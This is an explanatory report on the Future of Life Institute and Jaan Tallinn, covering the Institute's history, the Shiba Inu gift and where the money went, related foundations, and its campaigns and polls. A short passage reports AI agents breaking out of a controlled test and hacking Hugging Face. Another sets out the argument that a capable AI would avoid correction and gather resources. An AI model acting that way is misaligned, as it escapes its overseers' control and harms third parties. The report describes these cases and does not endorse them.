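# The Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn as funders of AI risk advocacy

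## Who are the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that campaigns, lobbies and makes grants to reduce the dangers of powerful technologies, artificial intelligence above all. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, sits on FLI's board and gives large sums to people working on the same problem. Both are among the main funders of AI risk advocacy, which is work to change public opinion or policy on severe risks from AI, rather than technical research on making AI safe. FLI also does a good deal of advocacy itself.

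### How FLI began

Five people founded FLI in March 2014. Max Tegmark was a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Anthony Aguirre was a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Viktoriya Krakovna later became a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Meia Chita-Tegmark, who is married to Tegmark, was a doctoral student at Boston University. The fifth founder, Tallinn, was the only one with a fortune. Some accounts give a slightly later date, probably because the Future of Life Institute's *Our history* dates the founding to May 2014, the month of the launch event at MIT.

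For years, volunteers ran the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Krakovna coordinated them, according to FLI's *About us*. FLI reported no salaries until 2021 in its Form 990s, the annual returns in which US nonprofits disclose their income, spending, grants and directors' pay. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* has the main figures from FLI's returns for 2014 to 2024.

In January 2015 FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, economists, lawyers and ethicists. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe. FLI used the money to set up what it describes as the world's first peer-reviewed grant programme in the field, and awarded $7 million to 37 research projects in the first round.

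Those headline figures differ from the sums FLI received and spent each year. Its total spending in 2015 was $1.7 million. From 2015 to 2018 it took in about $10.4 million in contributions and spent about $9.4 million, which suggests that a large gift arrived, and was spent, in instalments. It is hard to be sure, because the public copies of the returns do not name donors and Musk was not the only one. Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker, gave FLI $1.9 million, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*. By 2020 the Musk money had evidently run down, and FLI's income for the year was $482,479.

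### From research grants to campaigning

FLI began by bringing scientists together and funding their research. Its second conference, at Asilomar in California in 2017, produced a set of principles for AI development, and a second round of research grants followed in 2018. By then FLI had also begun to address the public directly. It released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons, in late 2017, and launched a formal campaign on such weapons in 2020. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, made FLI much richer by giving it a large number of Shiba Inu tokens. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI companies to pause, and since then most people who have heard of FLI have known it as a campaigner.

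The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Our people* page still includes an earlier appeal to researchers, in which the way to a safer future is "not to impede the development of this new technology but to accelerate our wisdom". FLI now calls for a prohibition on the most powerful kind of AI, and its home page carries the slogan "Fighting for a human future". Its staff list has 20 people under policy, including a labour outreach organiser and a UN engagement lead. It also has a liaison to American faith communities, on another team, and one grants manager.

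The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $46.2 million in 2025, according to its independently audited *Financial Statements*, which it filed with the German parliament's lobby register. It gave $26.7 million of that, or 58%, in grants to other charitable organisations. It spent $17.6 million on its own programmes, including $5.8 million on marketing and communications, which was more than its entire payroll. Measured by spending, FLI remained mainly a grantmaker, but it added a sizeable campaign operation and widened the sort of work it funded.

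### Who is president?

Sources disagree about who leads FLI, mostly because some are out of date. Anthony Aguirre is now president and chief executive, and Max Tegmark chairs the board.

Tegmark was FLI's president for most of its history. FLI named him as president in every tax return from 2014 to 2024, and he signed the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) as president, with Aguirre as executive director. A report by the news agency AFP on SpaceDaily still called Tegmark president in October 2025. A copy of FLI's staff page from July 2026 lists Aguirre as "President and CEO" and Tegmark as "Founder and Chair", and the captions on FLI's home page in December 2026 give the same titles. Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* also gave Aguirre the new title in September 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre*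 has the new title at the top but still has "Executive Director" in the biography underneath. The exact date of the change is unclear.

FLI's five founders still make up its board twelve years later. Chita-Tegmark is the secretary, and Krakovna and Tallinn are ordinary directors. Tallinn is not paid for his role.

### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn trained as a physicist in Estonia and made computer games with friends before he helped write the software behind Kazaa, a file-sharing program that millions of people used to swap music in the early 2000s. Several of the same programmers then built Skype, which let people make free voice calls over the internet. eBay bought Skype in 2005, and Tallinn became rich.

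Tallinn later came across the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who argued that a machine cleverer than its makers would probably destroy them unless they solved some very hard problems first. Tallinn sought him out, was persuaded that the argument deserved to be taken seriously, and began giving money to Yudkowsky's organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2011 he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with the philosopher Huw Price, and their conversation led them, with the astronomer Martin Rees, to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. "Existential risk" means anything that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. FLI was founded in 2014.

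Tallinn is a public advocate as well as a donor, and in April 2024 he gave the opening keynote at an intergovernmental conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna. Most of his giving now goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds and recommends grants, for which he provides most of the money. He has also invested in AI companies, including DeepMind and Anthropic, and his critics often bring this up.

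### Why some people think advanced AI could be catastrophic

Most large AI developers say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across all intellectual work. Some aim for superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly all of that work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2025 that superintelligence could arrive within five years.

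The worry starts with how developers build these systems. They train a very large network on enormous amounts of data, check how it behaves, and adjust it, rather than writing out the rules it follows. Nobody can yet tell what such a network is aiming at by looking inside it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who sat on a panel FLI convened to grade AI companies, described the systems as "giant black boxes" and said that nothing the companies were doing gave a quantitative guarantee of safety.

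Suppose next that such a system pursues goals over long periods. This is no longer speculative, since companies already sell AI agents that carry out tasks on their own. More money and computing power make nearly any goal easier to reach, and being switched off makes it harder. A capable enough system with slightly wrong goals would therefore have reason to gather resources and avoid correction, even if it didn't hate people. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, makes roughly this argument in IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*. People can notice and fix a fault in a weak system, but they may get no second attempt with one that outperforms them at planning, persuasion and hacking.

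In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that experimental agents had broken out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tegmark called the episode a "canary in the coal mine" in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*. It is decent evidence for the middle step of the argument, because the agents did slip past limits that OpenAI believed were in place. It is much weaker evidence for its conclusion, because the agents were far from superintelligent and OpenAI did find out.

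Belief in the danger from AI is fairly widespread, including at AI companies. In 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, as quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. The signatories included the chief executive of Anthropic, according to a photo caption in Michigan Public's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025), though the company has gone on building more powerful systems.

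People who accept that AI poses a risk still disagree about how large it is and what to do about it. Soares puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 50%, a personal estimate far higher than many researchers would give. Musk, who paid for FLI's first grants out of concern about AI, now talks more about abundance and a "universal high income". Other critics, such as the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell, object that talk of lost civilisations draws attention from harms AI is already doing. Among people who expect serious danger, the main dispute is whether developers can learn to control these systems while building them or must stop building first. FLI favours stopping the development of superintelligence.

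### What a pause and a ban would mean

In a 2023 letter, FLI asked AI companies to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. The idea was to use the time to write safety rules and then resume training.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which FLI released in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. The ban has no set end date and could be permanent. News reports blur the difference between this and a pause. For example, The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) described the statement as a call for a pause.

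Neither Aguirre nor Soares would switch off the AI products that people use now. Aguirre told Scripps News that the aim was to redirect development towards useful tools. He wants developers to need permission before they build a system, which they would get by proving that they can control it. Soares goes further and would stop all training of general-purpose systems, while allowing specialised ones for uses such as cancer research and self-driving cars.

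The standard objection to a pause or a ban is competition with China. President Trump said after the Hugging Face attack that he did not want restrictions that would leave the United States in second place. Aguirre replies that nobody, including Chinese leaders, benefits from a system that is out of control. This reply works for someone who already thinks superintelligence would escape control, but a government that expects to be able to steer it still has a reason to race. Both a pause and a ban therefore depend on persuading people about the risk, and the advocacy money funds that persuasion.

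### The kinds of organisation and the kinds of money

A research institute publishes studies. A lobby group tries to get particular laws passed or defeated by persuading legislators and officials. A campaign group tries to influence the public through advertising, petitions, films and the press, and a protest group organizes street demonstrations. In AI, these categories overlap. FLI calls itself an institute, but it also lobbies and campaigns, and it funds others to do all of these things.

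FLI is a 501(c)(3), the ordinary charitable category in US tax law, so donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. It must stay out of elections and may lobby only within limits. By default, lobbying may not be a substantial part of a charity's activities, with no dollar figure specified. A charity can instead choose a test based on spending, which caps lobbying at $1 million a year, or less for small charities. Lobbying here means pressing for or against specific legislation. A film or an open letter about the dangers of superintelligence usually falls outside that definition, so a charity can spend millions on public persuasion without breaking the rule. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby without limit and do some electoral work, but its donors get no deduction. Many advocacy groups run one of each. Neither kind has to publish its donors' names.

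Two further arrangements make money harder to trace. A new project often has no charity of its own, so a registered charity, called its fiscal sponsor, receives the grant on its behalf, normally for a fee. The funder's tax return may then name only the sponsor. With a donor-advised fund, the donor gives money to a charity that manages the account. The donor takes the tax deduction immediately and later recommends where the money should go. Legally, the managing charity is the giver, so the records name it and often omit the original donor.

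The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* confirms that Tallinn has donated to FLI in the past and takes part in its decisions as one of five directors, under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others. FLI adds that no other donor, past or present, influences its positions. It also refuses money from companies trying to build AGI, a rule that now excludes Musk's money. FLI's board has no formal part in Tallinn's own giving, which is mostly through SFF, so the two funders are linked through him but decide separately.

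## How did a gift of Shiba Inu tokens become an endowment, and where is it now?

FLI can pay for campaigns without asking Tallinn for money because Vitalik Buterin gave it Shiba Inu tokens in May 2021. Buterin had not bought or asked for the tokens, and FLI sold them for hundreds of millions of dollars. At the end of 2025, FLI had net assets of only $4.3 million. It had lost part of the money on investments and transferred most of the rest to other organisations. About half of the transferred money went to two organisations that FLI's own directors run. One of them, the Lightcone Foundation, now covers nearly all of FLI's costs.

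### The coins Buterin never asked for

Shiba Inu is a "meme coin", a cryptocurrency based on a joke and with little use beyond trading. Its anonymous developers launched it in 2020 on Ethereum, the network Buterin co-created. Anyone can send tokens on Ethereum without the recipient's permission, and the developers sent Buterin half of the supply of one quadrillion coins.

They did this to promote the coin, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*, which summarises a long post by Buterin. The gift put half the coins in the hands of one of the most famous people in cryptocurrency, and made the other half scarcer as long as he left his alone.

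In the spring of 2021 the price shot up, and Buterin's coins were worth more than $1 billion on paper. He thought the bubble would burst quickly, so he hurried to do something useful with them. He swapped some for ether, Ethereum's own currency, and gave the proceeds to several causes. He "burned" about 410 trillion coins, roughly four-fifths of what he had received, by sending them to an address that nobody can open. He split the rest about equally between CryptoRelief, which was raising money for medical relief in India, and FLI.

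Buterin chose FLI because he liked its plans at the time, which covered biological and nuclear dangers as well as AI. FLI describes the gift as unconditional. Buterin has since distanced himself from FLI's turn towards political campaigning, but the terms of the gift don't let him take the money back or redirect it.

### Why thinly traded coins are hard to sell

The paper value of a holding is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins. That price may come from a purchase of a few hundred dollars. It is a fairly accurate guide to what a small trader will get for a coin, but a poor one for someone with trillions of coins, because there may not be enough buyers.

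Uniswap, an exchange on Ethereum where people traded a lot of Shiba Inu in 2021, makes the problem easy to calculate. It has no list of buyers. It has a pool containing some amount *x* of the coin and some amount *y* of ether, and a formula keeps *x* times *y* constant. Someone who puts *q* coins into the pool therefore takes out

*y* × *q* / (*x* + *q*)

worth of ether, ignoring fees. However large *q* gets, the payout never reaches *y*. A seller can't take out more ether than other people have put in.

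In a made-up example, a pool holds $50 million of ether and $50 million of the coin at the current price. Someone sells it coins worth $600 million at that price, all at once. The seller gets 50 × 600 / 650, or about $46 million, and the coin's price falls by more than 99%.

Buterin expected FLI to get between $10 million and $25 million for its coins, and his guess looks sensible. He thought the price was about to collapse, and because Ethereum's ledger is public, traders could watch FLI's coins move and try to sell before FLI did.

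His estimate was far too low, probably because FLI could sell gradually. The formula calculates the result of one enormous sale into one pool. Selling in small amounts over weeks or months gives new buyers time to arrive, and they kept arriving in 2021. Large exchanges began to list the coin that May, and its price reached a new peak in October. It is unclear exactly when FLI sold or who handled the sales.

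### $665.8 million, $549.5 million or $500 million?

The size of the gift became widely known in March 2024, when Politico published Brendan Bordelon's article "The little-known AI group that got $660 million". InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center that tracks advocacy groups and their donors, cites the article in its profile of FLI. People have since quoted at least three figures for the gift, all of them defensible, but they measure different things.

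The largest figure, $665.8 million, is a valuation. US charities record donated property at its market value when they receive it, and FLI reported $665,882,523 of non-cash gifts (which rounds to $665.9 million) on its 2021 Form 990, according to Intellispect, a website that republishes data from nonprofits' tax returns. FLI didn't itemise the gifts, but its income the year before was under half a million dollars, so nearly all of the total must have been Buterin's coins.

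The $549.5 million is FLI's total revenue for 2021. It is tempting to treat this as the proceeds of the sale, but the sum behind it is a little different:

- $670.5 million in gifts, which includes $4.6 million in cash
- plus $2.6 million in investment income
- minus $123.6 million lost on selling assets for less than their recorded value

Excluding cash gifts and investment income, FLI would have made $542.3 million from the coins if it had sold them all in 2021 and the whole loss had come from them.

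FLI may not have sold all the coins by the end of 2021, when it had $413 million in cash, savings and securities, and another $123.9 million under "other assets". Those other assets may have been unsold coins, but this is unconfirmed. If they were, FLI had raised only about $418 million by then and still had coins to sell in 2022, when cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. Buterin's figure of about $500 million lies between the two totals and is probably the best short answer to how much spendable money the gift gave FLI.

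Even at the lower end, FLI realised more than 60% of the recorded value. Buterin had expected something between 1.5% and 4%.

### FLI's accounts from 2021 to 2025

FLI's income, spending and wealth varied widely from 2021 to 2025. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from its 2021 tax return, its *Statements of Financial Position* for 2022, its *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024, and its audited accounts for 2025.

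| Year | Gifts and investment income | Gains or losses on assets | Grants made | Total spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 673.1 | −123.6 | 13.5 | 16.1 | 537.1 |
| 2022 | 4.4 | −150.8 | 372.7 | 379.0 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 5.1 | 0.9 | 9.2 | 16.3 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 21.3 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 17.4 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 45.4 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 46.2 | 4.3 |

The 2021 loss covers only assets that FLI sold that year, so that row is about a million dollars out.

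FLI first reported $9.9 million in grants for 2023, but the audited figure is $9.2 million. The difference matches, almost to the dollar, the $657,760 that FLI spent on contracts and awards that year, so FLI seems to have moved that item from grants to its own programmes. The 2022 total comes from the earlier document and may include a similar item, but it would be too small to matter.

### What happened in 2022

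FLI started 2022 with $537.1 million and ended it with $11.6 million. Most of the drop came from grants that FLI made.

But FLI did lose $150.8 million on its investments in 2022, or 28% of what it had at the start of the year. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost about 18% that year, counting dividends. FLI would have lost much more if it had kept the money in cryptocurrency.

The loss also explains why FLI's tax filings show revenue of minus $85.6 million for 2022, according to ProPublica. Form 990 revenue includes losses on assets a charity has sold but excludes changes in the value of assets it still holds. That year FLI lost $90.0 million on assets it sold and about $61 million on assets it kept.

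The rest of the fall is the $372.7 million that FLI granted to charitable organisations. Kindora, a website that profiles grantmakers, lists the American recipients that FLI named in its tax returns. It gives many of the grants the wrong year, but matching them against the number of grants per year on Grantable, a similar website, puts five of them in 2022:

- $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation
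- $25.0 million to establish the Future of Life Foundation
- $2.95 million to the Improve the News Foundation, a news project
- $1.1 million to the Biocomplexity Survival Alliance, to launch a conservation project called Wise Ancestors
- $0.2 million to the Good Ventures Foundation, for an AI fellowship programme

The years given for the small grants are inferred, but those for the two large grants are solid because they match the recipients' own returns. The Lightcone Foundation reported $162,587,667 from related organisations in 2022, and Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, lists $25,025,000 in contributions to the Future of Life Foundation that year.

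These five grants total $191.8 million. FLI transferred $190.6 million of that to three organisations formally related to it, so very little was grantmaking in the usual sense.

The remaining $180.9 million or so, nearly half the total, is much harder to trace. FLI may have sent it abroad. Charities name their American grantees on Form 990 but report grants to foreign organisations by region. FLI's 2024 return, for instance, lists $331,550 of grants to "Europe" without naming a recipient. FLI also had a sister organisation in Geneva, Future of Life Institute Europe, that mainly made grants. If FLI gave it an endowment, that could explain why the money is hard to trace. This is a guess, though, and the money may have gone elsewhere.

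### The Lightcone Foundation and its relatives

The Lightcone Foundation is a charity with no employees, registered in Nevada in 2022. It has no connection with Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley group that SFF has funded. Siviq, another website that republishes tax returns, has the foundation's return for its first year.

Four of FLI's five directors made up Lightcone's whole board. Max Tegmark was president, Anthony Aguirre was secretary, Meia Chita-Tegmark was treasurer, and Tallinn was the fourth director. Lightcone counted only one of them as independent, presumably Tallinn, since FLI paid the other three that year.

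Lightcone received $112.6 million of its money as publicly traded securities, which FLI transferred without selling them first. Lightcone then put $10 million into a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a California charity. FLI had given the same charity $10 million in 2021 for work supporting FLI's mission. After some investment losses, Lightcone ended 2022 with $147.7 million. Most of this was in publicly traded securities, with about $6.5 million in hedge funds and $11.6 million in private companies.

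The main flows look like this:

- Buterin gave FLI tokens, which FLI valued at $665.9 million (2021).
  - FLI gave the Lightcone Foundation $162.6 million (2022) and probably another $6.5 million (2023).
    - Lightcone put $10 million into a donor-advised fund (2022).
    - Lightcone gave FLI $45.2 million (2025).
  - FLI gave the Future of Life Foundation $25.0 million (2022).
  - FLI gave the Improve the News Foundation $2.95 million (2022).
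  - FLI gave unidentified recipients about $180.9 million (2022).

The legal hierarchy is nearly the reverse of what one would guess from the money. Both Lightcone and FLI file with the tax authorities as "supporting organisations" of the Future of Life Foundation, a charity that FLI created. According to Siviq, FLI describes its mission in its 2024 return as supporting that foundation.

There is a good practical reason to do this, although FLI hasn't publicly given it as its motive. A US charity that gets nearly all its money from one donor usually becomes a private foundation. Private foundations pay tax on their investment income, have to distribute about 5% of their assets each year and can barely lobby. A charity can avoid that status by existing to support another charity that qualifies as public. FLI reported spending $401,201 on lobbying in 2024, so it would have had to change what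 it does as a private foundation.

The group has grown since. Aguirre now also sits on the boards of Future of Life Europe, Future of Life Asia, Future of Life Action and Research, Wise Ancestors and the Windfall Trust. In 2022, Lightcone also listed several other related charities, including the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Civil Liberties Foundation.

These organisations share staff and costs, and owe one another money. At the end of 2025 the Future of Life Foundation owed FLI $959,308 for payroll and other costs, and FLI owed the foundation $430,343 for consultants. Related organisations can also pay FLI's directors, so FLI's accounts alone are not enough to establish what its leaders earn. FLI paid Tegmark $466,421 in 2022. In 2024 it paid him nothing, and a related organisation paid him $457,840. In 2025 FLI paid one director $470,826 through its payroll and another $333,185 in consulting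 fees, without naming either in its accounts.

### How the money comes back

FLI had only $1.2 million left at the end of 2023, not enough to pay for another year of work. It had received investments worth $4.25 million that year from a donor it didn't name in its accounts. In 2024, related organisations gave it $21.05 million, also in investments, most of which it sold for cash during the year. Other donors gave $86,620.

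In 2025 the Lightcone Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $45,197,838. All other donors together gave $36,821, less than 0.1% of what FLI spent that year. Lightcone is the donor that, according to FLI's audited accounts, supplied 99% of its revenue.

The same people run FLI and Lightcone, and FLI supplied Lightcone's money. FLI therefore depends on its own former savings rather than on an outside patron, so it doesn't have to please a donor, but ordinary supporters also have hardly any financial influence over it. It reports more than 1,800 donations since it began, but losing every outside donor in 2025 would barely have affected its finances.

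FLI's grants from 2021 to 2025 come to about $429 million, but that total may count some money twice. At least $197 million went to related organisations, and some of that has already returned to FLI as income, which FLI could then grant again. An estimate of how much FLI has given to other people's work should therefore leave out the 2022 transfers entirely.

### Is it really an endowment?

An endowment is usually money that an organisation invests and mostly leaves alone, living off the returns. The Future of Life Institute states on its finances page that part of Buterin's gift "serves as an endowment" and provides long-term stability, and that in 2025 its "funds functioning as an endowment" covered the gap between its income and its spending. The page doesn't mention the Lightcone Foundation. To learn where the funds are, a reader has to find the note on related parties near the end of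 the audited accounts.

FLI's description fairly states what the money is for, but the money is easier to spend than the word "endowment" suggests. Buterin attached no conditions. Form 990 has a question on whether a charity, or any related organisation, holds assets in an endowment, including one that its board set up itself. Lightcone answered no for 2022, and so did FLI for 2024. Lightcone did record its assets as subject to donor restrictions, but the donor was FLI. The directors could apparently spend all the money next year, as long as it went to the charities' purposes.

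FLI is spending the gift faster than a university would spend an endowment. A common rule of thumb is to withdraw about 5% of an endowment each year. At that rate, FLI would need about $900 million to draw $45 million a year, which is more than the tokens were worth even on the day it received them.

### How much is left?

FLI itself had $4.3 million at the end of 2025, enough for about five weeks at that year's rate of spending. The endowment is held elsewhere, and its size can only be estimated.

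Lightcone had $147.7 million at the end of 2022, and FLI probably gave it another $6.5 million in 2023. Lightcone then gave FLI $45.2 million in 2025. If the $4.25 million and $21.05 million that FLI received in the two years before also came from Lightcone, Lightcone would have had about $84 million at the end of 2025 with no investment returns, or about $116 million with returns of 7% a year. The higher figure is more plausible because most of its investments were publicly traded securities, and stock markets did well over those three years. Both figures could be too high if Lightcone also gave money directly to others.

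The finances of the rest of the group are much less certain. The Future of Life Foundation started with $25.0 million and has been operating since 2022, so it has presumably spent some of that. The largest uncertainty is the $180.9 million that FLI gave to unidentified recipients. If it went to a related organisation that kept and invested it, the group may be several times richer than Lightcone's accounts alone show.

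The group had an estimated $88 million to $370 million left at the end of 2025, not counting whatever remains in the donor-advised funds. The lowest estimate applies if Lightcone earned nothing, the Future of Life Foundation spent everything it had, and the untraced $180.9 million left the group in 2022. The highest applies if all the money earned 7% a year, the Future of Life Foundation spent nothing, and the untraced money is still in the group.

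If FLI kept spending at its 2025 rate and earned no further investment returns, its money would last about two more years in the poorer case and about eight in the richer one. Spending it all could make sense to people who think the decisive years for AI are close, but the groups that FLI funds would have to find other money before it ran out. The later tax returns of the Lightcone Foundation and the Future of Life Foundation, which US law requires both to show to anyone who asks, would narrow the range a good deal. The accounts of the Geneva organisation might resolve the remaining uncertainty.

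## What campaigns does the Future of Life Institute run itself?

Since 2023 FLI has published two open letters and a declaration of principles, bought advertising, held a political conference in Washington and lobbied governments, all under its own name. It pays for this mostly out of what remains of Buterin's gift. Marketing and communications cost it $5.8 million in 2025, an eighth of the $46.2 million it spent that year. FLI reports in its audited accounts that it did no fundraising in 2025, so none of the $5.8 million was spent on appeals for donations. It doesn't break the total down by campaign, and the only public figure for a single campaign is an upper limit on the cost of the advertising.

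### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling for a six-month pause. FLI wanted outsiders to be able to verify that companies had stopped.

More than 30,000 people signed, according to *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, an AFP report on TAG24. The best known were Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research underlies much of modern AI. FLI did not check names properly at first, and the list included false signatures for Xi Jinping and for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

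The real signers had different reasons. Bengio publicly endorsed the six-month pause. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI companies, was more worried about AI-generated propaganda than about extinction. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, signed even though he doubted that a six-month pause was the best idea. The 30,000 signatures are therefore good evidence of unease about AI but not of support for a pause.

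The letter failed at its main aim, since no major developer paused. Musk had predicted this, and he went on to found a competitor, xAI. The AI ethics researchers Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell criticised the letter, which cited a paper they had written on the dangers of large language models. Mitchell argued that the letter advanced the priorities of FLI's supporters.

The letter did make FLI far better known. In October 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited FLI to give its views on AI regulation to a group of senators. The letter probably helped FLI get the invitation, although ChatGPT had already put AI on Congress's agenda. The letter was also probably cheap, since it can only have been part of the $7.1 million or so that FLI spent in 2023 on salaries and everything else except grants.

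### The Statement on Superintelligence

By October 2025 FLI had dropped the fixed time limit, and its Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban that would last until certain conditions were met. Anthony Aguirre said the matter was urgent because superintelligence might be only one or two years away. He was counting on people at every level of society to realise this and stop it.

The Nation Thailand put the number of signatories at launch at over 800. Many came from outside technology, including Prince Harry and Meghan, the actor Stephen Fry and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed. The AI specialists included Bengio, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks.

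Hinton and Bengio know the technology as well as anyone, so their signatures are some evidence that the danger is real. Bannon's and Rice's signatures are evidence that people with opposite politics will publicly back a ban, which matters to legislators, but they are not evidence about whether superintelligence would escape control.

In a poll FLI published alongside the statement, 64% of Americans agreed that superintelligence "shouldn't be developed until it's provably safe and controllable", and 5% wanted developers to build it as quickly as possible.

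The meaning of the poll result depends on how people understood the word "provably". Engineers can prove mathematically that a small program meets its specification, but nobody knows how to do this for a large AI model. If the 64% meant it literally, they want a ban that might never end. But many of them may have taken "provably safe" to mean "properly tested", as with a new medicine, and they could agree with the poll question and still oppose FLI's ban.

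The 5% figure has a similar weakness, because "as quickly as possible" is an extreme option that people who are content with the present pace, or who want light rules, might not choose. The poll shows that very few Americans want an all-out race. It is weaker evidence that most would support a prohibition after hearing its downsides, such as the risk of falling behind China or of getting new medicines later.

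Besides appealing to the public, FLI grades AI companies on safety in its AI Safety Index. When it released the December 2025 edition, it announced that five leading companies had answered its questionnaire for the first time. This result is modest but concrete, because the companies had to put some of their safety practices in writing.

### Protect What's Human

FLI launched an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, on 9 February 2026 to press for federal and state AI safety rules. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), an FLI press release from March, gave the budget as "up to $8 million". The ads were then running in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

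AFP reported this as an $8 million campaign, but $8 million was the maximum, and FLI may have spent much less. FLI's 2025 accounts end before the launch, so its 2026 accounts will be the first audited ones to cover the advertising. If FLI spent the full $8 million, the campaign cost over a third more than all its marketing in 2025.

There is no good public evidence of what the ads changed. FLI could measure this by polling similar voters in places where the ads did and didn't run, before and after the campaign. A national poll couldn't isolate their effect, because five states hold only a small share of the country's voters and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face put AI in the news everywhere.

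### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration on 4 March 2026. Participants had drafted it at several workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) dates the meeting to 26 to 28 January.

According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a repost of an article in The Verge, about 90 people attended the private meeting at a Marriott hotel and did not know who else was invited until they arrived. Church leaders and conservative academics sat beside union officials and left-wing organisers. The article dates the meeting to early January, but the date on the declaration is more likely to be right.

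The declaration contains 33 principles (AFP counted 34) on five themes:

- human control of AI
- limits on how much power a few companies can gather
- protection for children, families and relationships
- personal freedom, including privacy
- the duty of AI companies to answer for harm

Signatories want AI systems to identify themselves as artificial, and they oppose giving AI legal personhood. They want companies to test chatbots before release for risks such as increased suicidal thoughts, and they want criminal penalties for executives responsible for the worst harms. The October statement's ban on superintelligence is also one of the 33 principles.

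This mixture helps explain how FLI assembled such an odd coalition. The endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. A teachers' union has obvious reasons to care about children who form attachments to chatbots, and an actors' union about AI that replaces performers. Their endorsements don't show how much either union cares about superintelligence, or whether it would use any of its political influence to push for a ban.

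Some signed with reservations. Project Liberty Institute, which works on internet governance, attached a note saying that the provisions on liability and on competition between AI companies needed further work.

### The poll on the declaration

FLI also commissioned a poll on the principles. FLI's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports the results of an online survey of 1,004 likely US voters, conducted on 19 and 20 February 2026. On most topics, respondents chose between two opposing statements. They also rated their agreement with individual principles, including the ban on superintelligence. The last column below is 100 minus the sum of the two published figures.

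| Topic | FLI's position | Opposing position | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall approach to AI | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Human control | 77% | 11% | 12% |
| Limits on AI companions, especially for children | 73% | 15% | 12% |
| Legal responsibility for harm | 72% | 15% | 13% |
| Preventing AI monopolies | 69% | 16% | 15% |
| Ban on superintelligence until it is safe | 69% | 9% | 22% |

The headline result, 80% against 10%, comes from a lopsided choice. One statement combined human control, limits on concentrated power, protection for children, strong privacy rights and accountable companies. The other described fast progress with few rules, in which markets decide what works. It didn't mention cures for diseases, higher wages or competition with China, which are the usual arguments for fast development. A voter who cared only about protecting children would have had to choose FLI's statement.

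The superintelligence question has a different problem, because respondents rated a single statement and people tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, especially on subjects they haven't thought about. It also has the largest uncommitted share, at 22%. The result is close to October's 64%, but the two polls used different wording and populations (likely voters in one, Americans generally in the other), so the difference isn't evidence that support rose.

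FLI reports a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points either way. For a simple random sample of 1,004 people the margin is

0.98 / √1004 ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points.

A margin of 4.7 points corresponds to a random sample of about 435 people. The difference from the actual sample size presumably reflects the weighting, which FLI used to match the 2024 electorate and count inattentive respondents less. The weighting was sensible, but the margin covers only random error, and biased wording can move a result by much more than five points.

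Even so, the support across parties is probably real. FLI's overall position had the backing of 89% of Kamala Harris's voters and 73% of Trump's, and fairer wording would have to change many answers to bring the Trump figure below half.

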